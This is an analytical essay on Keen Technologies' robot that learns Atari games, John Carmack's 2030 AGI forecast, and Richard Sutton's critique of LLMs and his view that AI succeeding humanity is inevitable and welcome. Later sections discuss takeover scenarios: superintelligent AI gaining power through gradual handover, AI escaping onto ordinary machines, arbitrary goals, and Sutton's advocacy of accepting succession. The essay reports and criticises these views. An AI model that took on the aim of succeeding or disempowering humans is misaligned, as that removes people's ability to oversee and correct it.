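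Much of the work went into making the machine last. Plastic gears wore out, so the team switched to metal ones. The robot's jerky movements then wore out the joysticks, so the team made the movements smoother. They also added a reflex that briefly cuts a motor's force when it draws too much current. After that, the robot ran for weeks with the same joystick. The system takes about 165 milliseconds, or roughly ten frames of the game, to go from picture to joystick movement, which is comparable to a human reaction. This doesn't include the time the network needs to choose an action.

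In the main experiment, the agent learned six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, in runs of five and a half hours, with at least four runs per game. It improved on all six, and nobody had to step in during the nearly 145 hours of runs. The agent learned each game separately, so the experiment did not test whether it could remember one while learning another. The researchers reported average reward and did not compare the agent with human players, so Carmack's hope of human-level play remains unconfirmed.

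A second experiment bears more directly on continual learning. The researchers moved trained agents to another robot built to the same design. With learning switched off, the agents did worse on all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. In two of the games, the researchers let agents keep learning on the new robot, and the agents improved.

This is good evidence that tiny physical differences matter and that further learning helps, but it doesn't show that continual learning is the only answer. Engineers who train robots in simulation often vary the simulated body so the agent learns to tolerate such differences. Javed and colleagues left a comparison with simulation training for later.

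The agent was fairly conventional. It learned from stored experience and adjusted its weights with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of training neural networks. A month later, after leaving Keen, Sutton and Javed argued in Oak Lab's first research post that neither SGD nor Adam can separate useful signals from noise, The Next Web reported. Carmack, by contrast, called Adam "still very hard to beat" in his 2025 slides. Using familiar methods made sense for testing a new robot, but it also means that the paper contributes a good test bed rather than one of the half-dozen missing insights.

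### What Carmack forecast for 2030

When Keen announced its funding in August 2022, Carmack was aiming for "something that behaves like a human being or like a living creature", which people could then educate, according to Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M*. In the February 2023 interview, he gave "maybe a 60% chance" of seeing "clear signs of life" of AGI in 2030, up from even odds three or four years earlier. He put the chance by 2050 at about 95%.

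Carmack used "signs of life" to mean a being running on computers that most people would recognize as intelligent and conscious, and "sort of on the same level" as humans. It would not need to have much economic effect at first. Later in the interview, he lowered the bar to the equivalent of a toddler, conscious and teachable but unable to multiply. Engineers and developmental psychologists could then study and improve it.

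Carmack's 60% was the chance that anyone would succeed. He gave himself a couple of percent, and said it would be "incredibly hubristic" to be confident that he would get there before OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories. Both figures are rough personal estimates. In the same interview, he said the breakthrough was very likely to come "in the 2030s", which is at best loosely consistent with a 60% chance by 2030.

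When Sutton's hiring was announced in September 2023, Amii also described the goal cautiously, as "a genuine AI prototype by 2030", including documenting AGI signs of life. Carmack told Snyder that the toddler-level prototype was only a loose aim and that the company did not yet know which problems it had to solve: "We don't even have line of sight."

Headlines dropped these qualifications. Taproot Edmonton's *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030* (2023) replaced the prototype with finished AGI, and TweakTown's *John Carmack reckons we'll see an artificial general intelligence* described AGI as "fully realized in 2030". In the TweakTown article, Carmack himself said that "something really big and important" would be publicly visible in six to eight years, or between 2029 and 2031.

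Press reports also contradict each other about Sutton. Thubron, in *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030*, wrote that Sutton considered AGI infeasible with current coding techniques. TweakTown reported that he thought it seemed feasible with current technology. Both articles drew on The Register's coverage of the event. Amii's written announcement supports neither version, because Sutton's statement in it does not mention feasibility, only a "common view of what is needed" to create an artificial mind. Sutton told Snyder that Keen intended to develop fundamental algorithms by 2030 that could feed into an intelligent program. This suggests he thought the goal was within reach but needed new methods, a position either outlet could have misreported.

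Carmack gave another interview in November 2025, to D Magazine. The online profile *John Carmack* lists its headline as "John Carmack Predicts AI Won't Change the World as Much as People Think". The headline is about AI's effects and doesn't show whether he still holds his 60% estimate for 2030. It is consistent with his earlier remark that the first signs of life might have little economic impact.

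### What would count as success?

Keen has not published a test for signs of life. Without one, people could disagree in 2030 about whether the forecast had come true, as they already disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither named a test.

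If signs of life required only intellectual ability, 2026 systems would pass easily, since they do research mathematics and Carmack's standard is a toddler. They also do well on ARC-AGI-3, which is closer to what he had in mind. It puts an agent in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so the agent has to discover the goal and the rules by acting. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. This is strong evidence that an LLM-based system can work out a new game for itself.

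Other parts of Carmack's description are harder to satisfy. A toddler keeps learning for years and remembers much of it, but ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether a system still plays a game well after weeks spent on others. Carmack also challenged believers in imminent robot AGI to have a humanoid pick up a joystick and learn an obscure video game, which would also require controlling a body in real time. Keen's robot has learned with a joystick, but only one familiar game at a time. There is no agreed test for machine consciousness, and asking whether "most people" recognize it would measure public opinion.

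The forecast therefore looks partly fulfilled if it requires only quick learning in a new environment, and still open if the system must also keep learning as a child does. Keen could make the second reading testable by finishing its benchmark and setting a passing score before 2030. LLM-based systems could take the same test. If one of them passed first, and by 2030, Carmack's date would have been right even though the breakthrough came from the approach he chose not to follow.

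## Why does Sutton doubt language models yet expect AI to succeed humanity?

Sutton expects AI to take over from humanity, but he doesn't expect that AI to be an LLM. His argument for succession depends only on researchers eventually understanding how intelligence works, whether or not today's systems lead to that understanding. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned him about both views in *Richard Sutton* (2025).

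### What LLMs lack, according to Sutton

Sutton said in the conversation that LLM developers were "starting in the wrong place". Patel says in his headline that Sutton thinks LLMs are "a dead end", but Sutton didn't use that phrase in the conversation.

His reason is that an LLM learns what a person would say in a given situation rather than what will happen. He also denied that predicting the next word is a goal, because the prediction doesn't affect the words that arrive. For Sutton, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and a system without a goal has no right answer to check itself against. Patel pointed out that an LLM can predict a user's response if asked. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but said it would not be surprised by a different response, because it would not change as a result. Patel replied that models do adjust within a conversation, for example when they drop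 a failed approach to a maths problem and try another.

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton observed that methods built on human knowledge had repeatedly done worse than search and learning, which improve with more computing power. Many LLM developers cite the essay to support making their models bigger. Sutton thinks LLMs fit the lesson only in part, because they also depend on a finite supply of human text. He granted that a system could start from human knowledge and then learn from experience, but said that in practice this "has always turned out to be bad" because researchers get locked into relying on human knowledge.

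Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, replied that there is no sharp line between imitation and reinforcement learning. A model in training guesses the next word, is scored on the guess and adjusts, much like an agent whose task lasts for one word. But the model's guess doesn't change what it sees next, as an agent's action does, and that difference matters to Sutton. Patel is more convincing when he argues that a model of human behaviour gives trial-and-error learning a useful start. He compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but may still be a necessary stage. He also suggested that LLMs could keep learning through fine-tuning (further training on new material).

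Sutton said that understanding a squirrel would bring researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence, and that squirrels learn without anyone showing them the correct actions. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, agreed about how animals learn but denied that they start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, so evolution must have built in most of that skill. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train models on internet text, a process Karpathy called "our crappy evolution".

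That is a good answer to Sutton, because his own agents also need a starting point. He expects future agents to begin as copies of experienced ones, but someone still has to train the first agent.

### The test of 2026 mathematics

In June 2026, Sutton argued that discovery requires a system to produce variants, evaluate them and keep the good ones. Ordinary generative AI produces variants but cannot evaluate them, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. Five months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's LLM, according to the newsletter Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a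 computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof doesn't contradict the June speech, because Sutton had exempted systems that can test their output. He named the programming tool Claude Code among those capable of "true creativity and true discovery". Lean supplied such a test for Alpöge's proof. But the exemption is very wide because, as Karpathy noted, leading laboratories now routinely add reinforcement learning to their LLMs. Sutton's criticism of "pure" generative AI therefore doesn't apply to most of what they are building.

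The proof is harder to reconcile with what Sutton told Patel in 2025. Patel had asked why developers couldn't add reinforcement learning to LLMs, which had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is "more like standard planning". In the August 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, he explained that the rules of Go determine what each move does and Lean determines what each step does in mathematics, so the system doesn't have to discover how its world works. He said the unsolved task is to learn a world model and then plan with it.

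Part of his claim survives this. A proof doesn't require experiments on an unfamiliar world, and Zahavy (2026) makes a similar distinction in *LLMs can't jump*, arguing that AI is quickly mastering formal proof but lacks a way to generate new explanatory hypotheses, as Einstein did for gravity. Still, Lean only checks whether each step is valid. It doesn't show which of the countless valid steps lead to a proof, and mathematicians had failed to find them for more than 160 years. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Claude's training began with human text, so the result is strong evidence against the idea that imitation is the wrong place to start.

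Even learning a model and planning with it looks less unsolved than Sutton suggested, since the LLM-based GPT-6 Astra worked out the ARC-AGI-3 games by playing them. It kept what it learned in its working notes rather than its weights, so Sutton can still object that this knowledge doesn't build up in the network over months and years. One reader of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* doubted that the knowledge has to build up there, since a system built around an LLM could learn continually even if the LLM didn't. Sutton's alternative, OaK, can't settle the matter yet. The Tech (2026) reported that at MIT in May 2026 he acknowledged having no large-scale examples of it to show.

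By August, Sutton was calling LLMs "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and estimating that fluent language makes up "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", which is a more defensible position than calling them a "dead end".

### The prediction and the welcome

Sutton told Patel that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by it, is inevitable. He gave four premises:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
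2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The conclusion is broad, since it would come true whether machines or enhanced people ended up in charge. Sutton also allowed that the outcome could be good or bad. Patel accepted all four premises and the conclusion, but objected to how Sutton feels about it.

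Sutton wants people to be proud of the transition from replication to design, which he ranks with the formation of stars, planets and life as one of the great stages of the universe. Humans, animals and plants can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. In his view, engineers will understand the intelligence they design, so they can change it faster and in more ways, and the designed beings can then design others.

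Sutton has predicted and welcomed AI's succession of humanity since at least July 2023, when he gave the talk *AI Succession* in Shanghai, before he joined Keen. He called succession inevitable and urged people to prepare for it instead of resisting it. He also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who saw intelligent machines as humanity's children and thought people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton presented the four premises in Shanghai in September 2025 and again told his audience to embrace the change.

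### Could people agree to stop?

"Inevitable" is a strong word for a conclusion that depends on four premises. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, there would be only about a 66% chance that all four were true. The premises are linked, though, because whether research goes past human level depends partly on whether people can agree to stop it.

A critic can accept that humanity has no common view of how to run the world and still think it could agree to ban superintelligence. Governments that disagreed about much else signed treaties to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals and limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence would likewise require agreement on only one issue. It would probably be harder to keep, because the reward for cheating would be greater and software is easy to copy, but these difficulties don't prove that a ban is impossible.

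Sutton's main reply is that people shouldn't want central control. In a lecture at the National University of Singapore, he said calls for it were rooted in fear and that it could turn authoritarian, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. His abstract for another talk, *The future of AI*, recommends "decentralized cooperation" instead. The danger of authoritarian control is real, but it doesn't make control impossible. A treaty between independent states is also a form of decentralized cooperation, so Sutton's own political ideal allows for a limit on AI.

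In Shanghai, Sutton also said that people and organizations who benefit from fear of AI were encouraging it. Some may be, but people who sell AI benefit from optimism about it, and neither motive shows whether AI is dangerous.

### Does power follow intelligence?

Among people, intelligence is only loosely related to power, even though humans dominate other animals largely because they are more intelligent, which makes it natural to expect superintelligent AI to dominate humans. Politicians, for example, control the nuclear weapons that physicists designed. Power also comes from property, office, law and armed force, and a society could try to deny all of these to AI systems. Sutton told Patel that most of humanity has no influence over who controls atom bombs or governments, and he didn't attribute this to a lack of intelligence.

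Sutton can answer by pointing to the words "over time". Suppose one company lets an AI make its investment decisions and earns more than a rival that relies on people. The rival will be tempted to do the same, and so will armies and governments. Each decision to hand control to AI can look sensible even if nobody wants the final result. This makes the premise plausible where rivals compete freely, but less so where they can agree on limits. The argument about power therefore depends heavily on the argument about coordination.

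The premise that researchers will understand intelligence matters more to why Sutton welcomes AI succeeding humanity than to why he predicts it. Companies build LLMs without knowing in detail how they work, and Sutton complained to Patel that "we don't really know" what information they have. If such systems became superintelligent first, AI could succeed humanity without the understanding that Sutton celebrates.

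His own design would only partly solve this. At MIT, he imagined the core of an intelligent agent as "something like five pages of code". Its makers might understand those pages, but experience would set the agent's trillion weights. As with a child, nobody would have designed what the agent came to know, and if it formed its own subtasks, nobody would have chosen all of them.

### Why welcome it?

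Patel objected that a change can be inevitable, or even necessary, and still be bad. He said a Russian in the 1900s might have wanted to remove the tsar, but should have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks would bring before supporting them. He also didn't think it would help to regard AI systems as part of humanity, because Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand the future to them.

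Sutton replied that people's attitude to change depends on how good they think the present is, and he thinks it is "pretty bad". He also warned against feeling entitled to control the future just because humans were here first. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, since people who want different futures will come into conflict. He thinks people should work on local goals such as their own lives and families.

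The world's present problems are a reason to want improvement, but they don't show that succession by AI would be an improvement. The charge of aggression also applies at least as well to people who build superintelligence, because they would be imposing a future on everyone else. Someone who opposes superintelligence for their children's sake is pursuing the kind of local goal Sutton recommends.

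Another worry is that AI successors might lack what people value. When Patel asked what reward a general agent would pursue, Sutton said that "the reward function is arbitrary", though he wanted it to include a growing understanding of the world. A highly intelligent agent could therefore pursue something no person cares about. Sutton said it was "our choice" whether to see AI systems as offspring and celebrate their achievements. That choice may change how people feel about the systems, but not what the systems do. Sutton also warned of a similar danger to AI itself, that a digital mind absorbing knowledge from another might take in "hidden goals" that could destroy it.

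*A case against successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin*, a reply to this kind of thinking, argues that even someone like Gavin, who tries to judge from a universal viewpoint and not as a human, should prefer humanity. It claims that evolution made people into self-improving beings with a long record of progress, whereas AI is merely designed. This reverses Sutton's ranking of replicated and designed beings, but it is not very persuasive against him because his designed beings could also improve themselves. The worry about arbitrary goals is stronger, since a system can get much better at pursuing something worthless.

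### Raising children

Patel suggested a middle way, in which developers could try to teach AI honesty and a refusal to do harm, as good parents do for their children without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there were values that everyone could agree on. Patel said there probably weren't, but that this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education.

Sutton then accepted the idea of teaching general principles and added that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". But he expected children to keep developing values that seem strange to their parents. In an earlier University of Toronto talk, he had similarly questioned whether AI systems' goals should always match those of humans and called the systems "successors", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*.

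AIs may differ from children in two ways that make the comparison less reassuring. Human children inherit much of their parents' emotional make-up, while an AI might inherit none of it. Each child also has to grow up separately, but Sutton expects developers to copy a trained agent instead of training each one afresh, so a mistake in training one agent could spread to millions of copies.

His condition that change be voluntary is even harder to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If succession is inevitable, it will happen even if some people object, and for them it won't be voluntary. Sutton could reply that each small step would be voluntary even if the overall result were not, as when companies hand over one decision after another, but people with no say in those decisions would still have to live with the result.

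### Would humans become irrelevant?

In the August 2026 interview, Alfred Lin of Sequoia asked whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded. Sutton replied, "I don't think that's true at all", and said the world would become "even more exciting and interesting for humans".

This fits his prediction if being relevant means having an interesting life. People could lose power and still have families, work and new things to discover. Sutton thinks most people already have little say over world events, so he may not see losing power as a great change for them. Enhanced humans could also be among the successors. But if being relevant means having a say in what happens, the denial is hard to reconcile with a future in which more intelligent beings hold the power, and even harder to reconcile with Moravec's advice to bow out.

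In *Why We Shouldn't Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow draws on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom to argue that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their choices without regard to their interests, even if that person never does. On this view, succession to AI would be a serious loss even if the AI treated people as well as a kind owner treats a pet. Sutton's promise of an exciting world doesn't address that loss.

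### What Carmack has said about risk

Carmack's best-known remarks on AI risk concern how quickly AI could become dangerous, not whether it should succeed humanity. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he rejected a fast takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to overwhelming power almost overnight. He reasoned that an early AGI would need a large set of specialized, closely connected computers, so it couldn't escape and run on ordinary machines around the world. He also thought much of the debate about AI ethics was premature until someone had a toddler-level system to study.

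Carmack's argument about hardware is a reason to expect some warning, but it weakens as more companies build suitable data centres. It also doesn't rule out succession, because Sutton's premise about power allows for a slow transfer. Someone who accepts Carmack's argument could either welcome Sutton's future or try to prevent it.

Keen hired Sutton after the *AI Succession* talk, but it may have wanted his algorithms without sharing his philosophy. Carmack's hope for a childlike AI that people could educate is, if anything, closer to Patel's picture of parents passing on values. Waiting for a toddler-level system before discussing the risks makes sense only if the system stays at that level long enough for people to study it. Carmack's case against a fast takeoff makes that more likely but doesn't guarantee it.
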